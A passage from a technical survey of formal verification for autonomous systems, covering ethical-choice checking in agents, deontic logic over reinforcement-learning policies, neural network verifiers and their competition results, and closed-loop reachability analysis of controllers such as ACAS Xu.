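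In a third verified scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head on. The rules require the agent to turn right, but the intruder keeps coming, and the planner generates plans for a left turn, an emergency landing and a return to base. AJPF let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so it covered every order in which the agent might try these plans. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and 54 states. Together, the properties establish that when the agent picks a plan that violates some concern, every plan it hasn't yet tried violates one at least as serious.

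Such a proof checks only that the agent follows its ranking, so it would not detect a wrong ranking. For example, the printed program for the brake failure numbers the four concerns in the opposite order from the text, with 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned one. An agent that used those numbers would continue straight into the manned aircraft while still following its ranking. The reversed order is probably a mistake in the printed listing, because the paper reports that the aircraft turns left.

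In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) therefore recommend a second kind of check, on specific scenarios where people agree about the right action. For the emergency landing, they added an empty field to the list of plans, ran the checker on every combination of available plans, and confirmed that the aircraft would use the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

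Dennis and Fisher also describe a smart home whose controller ruled out evacuating the occupants during a fire. Its rules came from the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers had given lit lamps a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. In a fire at night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. The wasted electricity therefore counted as a bad effect used to save lives, which the rules prohibited. Each line of the model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. Checking a scenario property such as "if there is a fire, always evacuate" exposes it.

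Researchers are still developing designs of this kind. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents a short program that chooses between actions in the same way, using numbered priority levels. If an attacker asks where somebody is, the program selects a lie, because protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50. It needs no explicit exception for lying to attackers, whereas SLEEC rules spell such exceptions out. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that its rules don't decide between them instead of picking one arbitrarily.

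### Beliefs, plans and motion

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) states in its abstract that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". The claim is limited to what the agent believes and to the plans available to it.

The beliefs may be false, for example because a camera has misread the scene, or true but badly labelled. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that steers a user with misleading emotional pressure. If an earlier component labels this as non-manipulative, their program will make the comparison correctly but use wrong facts. In most experiments, establishing the facts was artificially easy. Dennis and Fisher's *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) surveyed the main systems and found that the case studies either worked out the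 relevant facts by very simple means or had an "oracle" supply them. The aircraft's planners were hard-coded for each scenario.

The list of available plans may also be incomplete. If an aircraft's planner omits an empty field, the aircraft will land on the road, and the proof will still hold. Finally, the proof covers only the decision, so if a neural network does the braking, the proof doesn't show that the car will stop in time.

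Bremner, Dennis and colleagues write in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that, in an unpredictable world, nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, but one can show that it acts for the right reasons. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a regulator would distinguish a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. The reasons also matter in practice because the two cars need different repairs.

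Bremner and colleagues also argue that the lower layers of a robot resemble those of ordinary machines, which engineers already know how to validate. This is true of a conventional motor controller but not of a learned one. Their experiment partly addressed the problem with a safety margin. In a small arena, one humanoid robot protected another from a dangerous object. Danger began one metre from the object, but the protecting robot used a threshold of 1.5 metres to allow for errors in its predictions. Their proof concerned a Java model of the robot's Python code, and they recommend a checker that works on the Python directly.

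### Modelling a learned policy

An end-to-end network has no separate module to check, so the alternative is to describe its behaviour as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, the actions possible in each state, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward for entering each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can, usually with later rewards counting for less. Once the policy is fixed, chance alone determines which state follows the current one, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them.

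Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts thresholds on such probabilities. The formula P≥0.75[not eventually *playground*] requires a probability of at least 0.75 that a run never enters the playground.

Suppose a drone must fly past two cells that border a playground. In each cell, it moves on with probability 0.7, the wind blows it into the playground with probability 0.1, and it stays put with probability 0.2. Let *x* be the probability that it ever enters the playground from its present cell and *y* the same probability from the next cell:

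*x* = 0.1 + 0.2*x* + 0.7*y*

The drone can no longer reach the playground once it is past the last cell, so *y* = 0 there, which gives *x* = 0.125 for the second cell and 0.234 for the first. The drone therefore avoids the playground with probability 0.766, which satisfies the formula. With a third such cell, the probability would fall to 0.67 and the drone would violate the formula. A probabilistic model checker solves equations like this one for all the states at once.

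### What a machine does and what it ought to do

Temporal logic describes what happens, whereas an obligation states what an agent ought to do. In their earlier work on cars, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish four claims, no two of which are equivalent: that a car *will* change lanes, perhaps because it hits a slippery patch; that it *can* change lanes; that it *sees to it that* it changes lanes; and that it *ought to* change lanes.

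Deontic logic separates what a system ought to do from what it does, so it can express second-best duties, which apply when the system fails in its first duty. For example, a robot ought to keep the medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, the robot ought to see that an order is placed. Writing "the car ought to stop" as "the car always stops" loses this distinction. "Always *p*" implies *p*, so if the car fails to stop, the formula contradicts the facts. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the formula can't express what the car should do next.

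*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) combines deontic logic with PCTL. In the resulting logic, an agent ought to see to it that something holds if every policy with the highest expected reward guarantees it. The checker computes one such policy for the MDP, deletes every action the policy doesn't use, and passes the remaining Markov chain to a standard probabilistic model checker.

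### The playground and the cart-pole

The main example is a drone that carries a heart for transplant across a windy city, modeled as a small grid that includes a playground. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point in any other cell. It moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time and in a different direction otherwise. The policy with the highest expected total reward, 142, takes the short route and almost never avoids the playground. The drone is obliged to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75, which can nearly double the length of its route.

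To meet the obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adjusted the policy in small steps. Each step raised the probability of avoiding the playground if it was below 0.75, and raised the reward if it was above. The probability settled around 0.75 and the reward at almost 120. A second method, which tried to raise both at every step, brought the probability close to 1 with a reward just under 110. The first method therefore gained about 10 points of reward by letting roughly one flight in four cross the playground. They say that the threshold should come from a risk analysis.

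Another rule let the drone cross the playground if it visited a safety checkpoint. The best policy that visited the checkpoint scored below 40. The policy chose actions based only on the drone's current cell, so it couldn't switch to the short route after the visit. Obeying a rule about the past requires adding the relevant history to the state, which makes the model larger.

Their other experiment tested the method on a large model of a cart-pole, a cart on a track with a hinged pole that the controller must keep upright. The model had 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. Each obligation with a reported time took 21 to 25 seconds to check on an ordinary laptop. This is an early result about speed. They built the model from runs in which the cart moved at random, and they checked the model's own optimal policy, not a trained network.

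### Improving a policy within a rule

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a PCTL formula. Their algorithm starts from one such policy, then visits each state in turn, discards the actions that leave too low a probability of success, and switches to the best remaining action if this raises the reward. They present a proof that the process ends at a policy that satisfies the formula and that no single permitted change can improve. A better policy may still exist several changes away. In a test with four states the algorithm found the best policy, but in one with six it stopped at a worse one, and occasional random changes helped it escape.

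The proof appears to have a gap. The algorithm, as printed, tests the probability of success from the state whose action is changing, but the rule sets a threshold for the probability from the starting state. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the machine reaches state *s* with probability 0.9 and fails otherwise. If success from *s* is certain, the overall probability is 0.9. An action at *s* that has a higher reward and succeeds with probability 0.86 passes the test, but it lowers the overall probability to about 0.77. Running a model checker on the finished policy would catch the error, and is sensible with any method said to produce compliant policies.

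Drechsler and Plump report that Ghosh and Smith (2026) build models in which each action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use model checking to analyse how a drone behaves as its surroundings change.

### Whether the model matches the machine

A result about an MDP applies to the real machine only if the MDP describes the machine well. In the two-cell example, suppose the wind blows the drone into the playground with probability 0.12 instead of 0.1, and the drone stays put with probability 0.18. The probability of avoiding the playground then falls from 0.766 to 0.729, and the drone breaks the rule even though the proof about the MDP is valid. One remedy is to prove the property for a range of wind probabilities, but someone must then show that the true value lies within that range.

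The states are approximate as well. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016), which takes the figures for a drone's actions from small simulations, notes that models for verification have to be coarser than simulations. The state of a cart-pole is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. If 50,000 states are spread evenly, each number can take only about 15 values. A neural network could act differently between two neighbouring values, and the model wouldn't show it. A cart that moves at random also soon drops its pole, so its data may contain little information about long, well-balanced runs.

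Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state that models of this type accurately abstract neural policies, but the cart-pole experiment doesn't test that claim. To apply the method to a deployed network, an engineer would have to use the network's own action in each state, show that the network takes that action throughout the region the state represents, and measure the transition probabilities on the real machine.

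### Deriving "ought" from reward

A separate objection concerns the definition of "ought". If obligations are whatever the best policy guarantees, a bad reward produces bad obligations, and a machine that maximises its reward perfectly can never violate them. Before any adjustment, the drone's best policy nearly always crosses the playground, so in this logic the drone *ought* to see to it that it probably flies over the children.

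One reply is that the check is useful for diagnosis. The designers specify the obligation independently of the reward, and the checker tests whether the reward leads the controller to meet it. If it does not, the reward and the rule conflict, as they did for the drone, and the designers can change the policy without redesigning the reward.

Makarova and Abbas reply by separating two rewards. An explicit one describes the mission, such as delivering the heart quickly, and an unwritten one is the reward that meeting the obligation would maximise. The drone can then score well on its mission and still fail in its duty. They acknowledge, however, that researchers have proved that rewards assigned state by state cannot capture some requirements in linear temporal logic, and they suspect that the same holds for PCTL. The second reward would then have to score whole histories, and deciding which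 histories score well would require a logical statement of the rule, which the reward was supposed to supply.

The derivation seems unnecessary for a rule that comes from a statute, because an engineer can write the PCTL formula directly from the law and check the policy against it, whatever the reward was. Second-best duties still need a deontic logic, but that logic doesn't have to be based on reward. Makarova and Abbas point to one by van Berkel and Lyon that doesn't use utilities.

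## Proving properties of the network on its own

A model checker can try all 16 readings of four yes-or-no facts, but nobody can try every distance between 45 and 100 metres. A proof about a neural network therefore has to deal with whole ranges of inputs at once. The task has a standard form. Given a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of allowed outputs, show that:

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

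In the cruise controller's braking property, *X* is every situation where the gap is under 40 metres and closing at more than 5 metres per second, and *Y* is every negative acceleration. A proof of this property covers one pass through the network, not the closed loop.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

*y* = ReLU(*x* + 0.5) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

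Suppose *x* measures how far the car is below its set speed, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and *y* is the commanded acceleration in metres per second squared. For passenger comfort, *y* must never exceed 1.05. The network's command is 0 up to *x* = −0.5, rises steadily to 1 at *x* = 0.5 and stays there, so the network satisfies the rule. A graph makes this obvious, but nobody can graph a function of thousands of inputs, so verifiers calculate bounds on the output instead.

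The crudest method, interval arithmetic, keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity:

- *x* + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 1.5.
- *x* − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 0.5.
- *y* is therefore at most 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule. It combines the first unit's largest output, which occurs only at *x* = 1, with the second unit's smallest, which occurs only when *x* is 0.5 or less, so no single *x* gives both.

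A linear relaxation avoids some of this waste by bounding each unit with a straight line in *x* instead of a fixed number. The graph of a ReLU never rises above the line joining its two end points. For the first unit, the end points are 0 at *x* = −1 and 1.5 at *x* = 1, so:

ReLU(*x* + 0.5) ≤ 0.75*x* + 0.75

The second unit enters with a minus sign, so it needs a bound from below. Any line α(*x* − 0.5) will do, as long as the slope α is between 0 and 1. Subtracting gives:

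*y* ≤ 0.75*x* + 0.75 − α(*x* − 0.5) = (0.75 − α)*x* + 0.75 + 0.5α

A straight line is highest at one end of the range. With α = 0, the highest value is 1.5, at *x* = 1. With α = 1, it is also 1.5, at *x* = −1. With α = 0.75, the *x* terms cancel and the bound is 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125. No other slope gives a tighter bound, and 1.125 is still above 1.05, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

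The remedy is to split the range at *x* = 0.5 and treat the two parts separately. On the left, *x* − 0.5 is never positive, so the second unit outputs 0. The first outputs at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so *y* ≤ 1. On the right, neither unit receives a negative input, so both pass their inputs on unchanged:

*y* = (*x* + 0.5) − (*x* − 0.5) = 1

The command therefore never exceeds 1.0, which proves the rule. Interval arithmetic would still give an upper bound of 1.5 on the right-hand part, because it does not account for both units receiving the same *x*. Lowering that bound to 1.05 would require splitting the part into ten pieces.

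### Solvers, bounds and splitting

A ReLU unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which of the two applies, the unit is a linear formula. The small network has four combinations of on and off. With both units on, *y* is 1. With only the first on, *y* is *x* + 0.5 and *x* is at most 0.5, so *y* is at most 1. With both off, *y* is 0. The second unit cannot be on while the first is off, because *x* would have to be both above 0.5 and below −0.5. This covers all four combinations, so it is another complete proof that *y* never exceeds 1.05.

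Satisfiability solvers organise such a search by assuming the state of one unit, working out the consequences, and backing up when they reach a contradiction. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, also records the reason for each contradiction so that it can skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason. In the small network, it could record once that the second unit is never on without the first.

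A mixed-integer solver represents the same choice by a variable *z* that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with output *h* and an input *p* that lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the constraints are:

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *p*, *h* ≤ *uz*, *h* ≤ *p* − *l*(1 − *z*)

Setting *z* = 1 forces *h* = *p*, and *z* = 0 forces *h* = 0. Everything else in the network is linear, so a general-purpose optimiser can find the exact maximum of *y*. Both kinds of solver are complete, but they slow down badly as the number of undecided units grows.

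Linear bound propagation extends the straight-line calculation to deep networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, uses it to prove that some quantity *F* is positive over a box of inputs (here *F* would be 1.05 − *y*). The tool carries linear bounds through the layers until it has one linear function of the inputs that never exceeds *F* on the box. That function is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. If this minimum is positive, the property holds.

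Each undecided unit has its own slope, like the α above, and α,β-CROWN adjusts all the slopes together in small steps to tighten the bound, much as training adjusts weights. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser. Adjusting the slopes is still incomplete on its own, as in the 1.125 example above.

Branch and bound starts by computing a bound for the whole region, and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise, it splits the region in two and bounds each part. It discards the parts where the property is proved and splits the others again, until no parts are left or it finds a counterexample. For a ReLU network, this process can always finish, because the problem is linear once every unit is fixed as on or off.

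The verifier can split the range of an input, for example at *x* = 0.5, or split a unit's behaviour into two cases, on and off. Splitting inputs suits a controller that reads five numbers, since halving every range gives only 32 boxes. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving every range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers usually split units when the input is an image.

The parts don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of them at a time. Li and colleagues argue that satisfiability and mixed-integer solvers scale poorly because they can't exploit this hardware. Li and colleagues help develop α,β-CROWN, so they have a stake in this claim, but results from the field's annual competition support it. The families overlap in practice, since α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver for some smaller networks.

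### Why some networks defeat every method

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but a program that could always find one quickly could also be used to solve many other hard problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

One member of that family is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that turns such puzzles into networks. One way to build them, with the same number of units as in the benchmark, is as follows. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then

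ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

is 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network computes one such unit for every clause and subtracts their sum from 1, so its first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true. An input of 0.5 would be a way to cheat, so a second output adds up *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all the variables. That expression is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can decide whether any input makes the first output at least 1 while keeping the second at 0 has solved the puzzle.

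One input that violates the property is enough to disprove it, but a proof may have to rule out every combination of on and off among the undecided units. A network with 300 undecided units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

That is the worst case, and most useful problems are easier. Over a small region of inputs, most units are always on or always off, and one good bound can eliminate a huge number of combinations at once. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and biases, but only 123 of 200 about two vision transformers (networks built on the design behind language models) with fewer than 80,000 each. The transformers' designers had removed the easy questions, so the comparison is not quite fair. Cleaner evidence comes from ReluSplitter,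 a tool that rewrites a network into one that computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Engineers set a time limit and accept that some answers will be "unknown". They can then wait longer, split the region by hand, or train a network that is easier to verify. Certified training produces such networks, but it has drawbacks. One of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe classifies 57.7% of its test images correctly, and the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove that small changes to the pixels leave the answer correct for only 34.6%. Across six networks trained this way, the tool still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

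### From Reluplex to two seconds

The most studied controllers in this field belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its neural version consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

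In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver they tested on these networks. It adapts the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets some units temporarily violate the ReLU formula, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete.

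Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. One requires, roughly, that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. This is close to a rule a pilot would recognise, and it covers a range of distances, angles and speeds. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, so there were 186 cases to verify. The original verification times ran from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

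The competition now allows 116 seconds per question. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions, and each found that 139 of the properties hold and 47 do not. On the first 45 questions, which all concern true properties, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each, excluding startup time. Faster hardware explains only some of the gain, since even a minimal program written as a teaching baseline settled half of the questions. The check is also available in ordinary engineering software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows MATLAB users how to run it as one step in a longer example.

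The 47 failures deserve as much attention as the speed. A quarter of the queries about a collision-avoidance system end in a counterexample, a specific arrangement of two aircraft in which the network violates the property being checked. The counterexample doesn't show whether the network is wrong or the property is too strict, so someone who understands the aircraft has to examine each case.

### The state of the field

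The competition, VNN-COMP, gives every tool the same questions on computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on seven ranked tools, with 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine more in an extended track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, with 24 benchmarks in the main track and six in the extended track. The table covers the seven tools of 2025 and the most successful newcomer.

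| Tool | Place 2025 | Solved 2025 (of 2,699) | Wrong 2025 (strict / tolerant) | Place 2026 | Solved 2026 (of 3,373) | Wrong 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,575 | 0 / 0 | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,092 | 0 / 2 | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2,437 | 5 / 17 | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,101 | 0 / 19 | 5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 1,872 | 2 / 20 | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
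| nnenum | 6 | 1,596 | 0 / 0 | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 1,439 | 55 / 437 | 12 | 559 | 2 |

The winner solved 95% of the main-track questions in 2025 and 94% in 2026. Several hard benchmarks, including the vision transformers and a simplified object detector, moved into the main track in 2026, so the slight fall doesn't mean the tool got worse. One easy benchmark about small sentence classifiers raises both percentages. It supplied 1,080 of the questions each year, and without it the winner's share in 2026 is 91%.

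Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It came second, 56 questions behind a tool that several universities have developed for years, and had no recorded wrong answers.

Each wrong answer loses a tool 150 points. On the sentence classifiers in 2026, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers but lost 12,900 for 86 wrong ones, so it scored zero on that benchmark. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 wrong answers across the main track, largely because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted. The "wrong" column counts invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, together with false proofs, which are more serious because they could put a dangerous controller on the road.

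### When the verifier is wrong

For most questions, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers detect a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tools may therefore have made more errors than were recorded.

The gap between the two 2025 columns shows how many false proofs can go undetected under strict scoring. Rounding can change a network's outputs slightly from one computer to another, so a counterexample that only just breaks a property on one machine may not break it on another. Under strict scoring, a counterexample counted only if the property failed when the organisers ran the input themselves. Tolerant scoring also accepted near misses of up to a millionth, which revealed more false proofs.

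NNV, from Vanderbilt University, came first under strict scoring on a benchmark of 200 image questions, with 190 proofs and no penalty. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so the two tools contradicted each other at least 19 times. Under tolerant scoring, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as errors, and it dropped to last place on that benchmark. Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes those answers as unsound. On the sentence classifiers, it reported 795 proofs, and counterexamples from α,β-CROWN contradicted at least 362 of them.

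Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted inputs. One whose output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof, so contradictory results can remain. On a new adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 properties, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. Because 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, at least one property was reported as both proved and violated, yet no tool lost points.

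Benchmarks with known answers reveal more errors. SAT ReLU has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. In 2025 all 50 of its properties were false, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved and CORA reported 18. These counts match the number of errors that tolerant scoring added for each tool. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples that year. Its one recorded error in 2026 was on a new version of SoundnessBench.

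Other benchmarks may not expose a false proof. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties in the vision-transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Those proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed properties for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, even though it runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs fall inside the bounds it has calculated.

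### Proofs that a small program can check

Using two verifiers helps, but both may contain the same mistake, since several of the tools use the same methods or even the same library. A stronger remedy is to have the verifier produce a proof certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check.

For the two-unit network, a certificate could consist of the split at *x* = 0.5 and a short argument for each part. On the left, the second unit is off, and the line joining the end points of the first unit gives:

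*y* ≤ ⅔(*x* + 1)

The certificate supplies the multiplier ⅔ for the inequality *x* ≤ 0.5. Multiplying and adding gives *y* ≤ ⅔ × 1.5 = 1. On the right, the certificate records that both units are on, so *y* = 1.

The checker has to confirm that the two parts cover the whole range, that the line is at or above the ReLU at both ends of the left part, that each unit is on or off where the certificate requires, and that the sums never exceed 1.05. It doesn't have to repeat the search that led to the split at 0.5 and the value ⅔. Finding these is the hard part, and a mistake there can only produce a certificate that fails the check. The checker can also use exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the proof itself.

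This means people only have to trust the checker, which may be short enough for someone to read or verify formally. Bugs in the thousands of lines of code that make a verifier fast, including its GPU code and any parts that an AI wrote, would not endanger the result.

Certificates have two drawbacks. A certificate needs an entry for every part into which the verifier split the region, so the hardest proofs may be too long to store or check conveniently. It also covers only the network and formula in the files that the checker reads, so it can't show that the car runs that network or that the car's processor rounds numbers harmlessly.

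Verifiers do not yet routinely produce certificates. Kaulen and colleagues named requiring them from solvers as a long-term goal, and Ladner and colleagues repeated that goal a year later in almost the same words. Anyone who relies on a verifier for a safety claim today should at least ask whether it can produce a certificate and, if it can't, how well it performs on benchmarks with known answers.

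### What a "verified" network has been shown to do

Most problems in the competition concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when someone changes a chosen input slightly. For the vision transformers, the region around each photograph contains every image whose colour values all differ from the photograph's by at most 1/255 of their full range. A photograph taken a moment later would almost certainly lie outside that region. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, covers camera movements, but some are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of MetaRoom's 100 properties. Those proofs are correct as far as anyone knows, but they don't show what the robot would recognise after rolling forward by a centimetre.

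Local robustness also takes its expected answer from the label of the known image at the centre of the region. It gives no guarantee for the images the machine will receive, and it does not state what the machine should do. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls what these tools check "properties" rather than "specifications".

Some rules were hard to express because the competition's original language for properties had no direct way to compare two runs of the same network. One such rule is that a shorter gap must never make the cruise controller accelerate harder. A new version of the language, released in 2026, allows these comparisons directly. One of the first benchmarks to use it, named for this kind of relationship (monotonicity), contained 50 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50.

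Verification can cover larger input regions when the network is small and has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu and cersyve. Cersyve is a benchmark of control tasks in which a property must be checked for every state within fixed limits, but its networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 weights and biases and at most six inputs. The five-input cruise controller is of a similar size, so proving its braking property in full is realistic.

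There is currently no way to prove that a network that reads camera images follows the school-bus rule. The rule's set *X* would have to contain every image of a signalling school bus, in any light and from any angle, and nobody knows how to describe that set as ranges of pixel values.

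## Proving that the controlled machine keeps the rule

A proof that the machine keeps its rule has to cover the closed loop, because a network can pass every check on its individual outputs and still steer the machine into a collision.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Most research on the ACAS Xu networks checks single advisories, such as whether a network orders a turn when an intruder approaches head on. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked instead whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids the other aircraft. They assumed easy conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that responds instantly to each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. Every encounter began outside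 the system's range of 10 nautical miles.

They worked backwards from the collisions. First they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network read them, which left a finite number of inputs for a computer to try. Then they took each small set of collision states, computed which states one second earlier could lead there, and kept those in which a network would give the command that led there. They repeated this until no earlier states were left or they reached a possible start of an encounter.

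The search usually found a collision in under a minute. Replaying the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, produced the same collisions. In one encounter, a network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is flying slowly and still collides with it. This encounter would satisfy a property that only required a turn. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path.

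Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with the two aircraft always at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found 17 collisions on average, nearly all between a slow controlled aircraft and a fast intruder. Even 150 million simulations produced no collision in which the controlled aircraft flew faster than about 450 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

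A proof also covers part of the operating conditions. It shows that the system with rounded inputs never lets a collision happen if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It doesn't apply to the original networks, although a manufacturer could deploy the rounded version. It also checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss one between checks, since two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross a zone 1,000 feet wide in less than half a second.

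### Reachability, step by step

Most tools work forwards. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the machine can get into, and checks that the set includes no unsafe state:

1. Start with a set of states, such as a range of gaps and a range of speeds.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, using bound propagation.
3. Push the set and the range of outputs through the plant equations, to get a set that contains every possible next state and every state passed through on the way.
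4. If this set overlaps the unsafe states, stop without a proof. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new set.

Take the simple model of the following car from the first section, which acts every tenth of a second, with the leader at a steady 25 metres per second. Suppose the gap is between 49 and 51 metres and the follower's speed *v* is between 29.8 and 30.2. Suppose also that the network computes *a* = −2(*v* − 29), so that the car brakes harder the faster it goes. Over this range of speeds, *a* lies between −2.4 and −1.6. One step later:

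- The gap is at least 49 + 0.1 × (25 − 30.2) = 48.48 and at most 51 + 0.1 × (25 − 29.8) = 50.52.
- The speed is at least 29.8 − 0.24 = 29.56 and at most 30.2 − 0.16 = 30.04.

The range of speeds has widened from 0.4 to 0.48, but no car in the starting set can reach either end of it. A car at 29.8 brakes at 1.6, not 2.4, and slows to 29.64. A car at 30.2 slows to 29.96, so the true range is only 0.32 wide. Interval arithmetic has again combined values that never occur together, here the slowest car and the hardest braking.

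The error compounds at each step, as the computed range of speeds grows by a fifth and the true range shrinks by a fifth. After 50 steps, or five seconds, the computed range is more than 3,600 metres per second wide, while the true range is less than 0.00001 metres per second wide. The computed set is still a valid over-approximation, but it is too wide to rule out a crash.

A tool can avoid this by carrying the formula from step to step instead of the range. Substituting *a* = −2(*v* − 29) into the plant equation gives a next speed of 0.8*v* + 5.8, and the range narrows as it should. A real network isn't a single straight line, so the tool carries an approximate formula and a bound on its error. Many tools use Taylor models, which are polynomials in the starting state with an error interval attached. The errors still add up over many steps, and if the bounds become too wide, the tool can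 split the starting set into smaller boxes.

According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools that joined a network analysis to a separate plant analysis often had large over-approximation errors. *Closing the Loop* describes a second family of tools that encode the network and the plant together as a mixed-integer problem. These tools keep the relations between quantities but cannot handle large networks. The paper's own method lays out all the time steps as one computation and applies branch and bound to it, splitting both the network's units and the approximations of the physics. The paper still calls scalability the central obstacle.

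Some failures to prove safety are unavoidable. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that computing the exact reachable set is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, so no program can do it in every case. A controller that a tool fails to certify may therefore still be safe.

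### Five seconds behind a braking car

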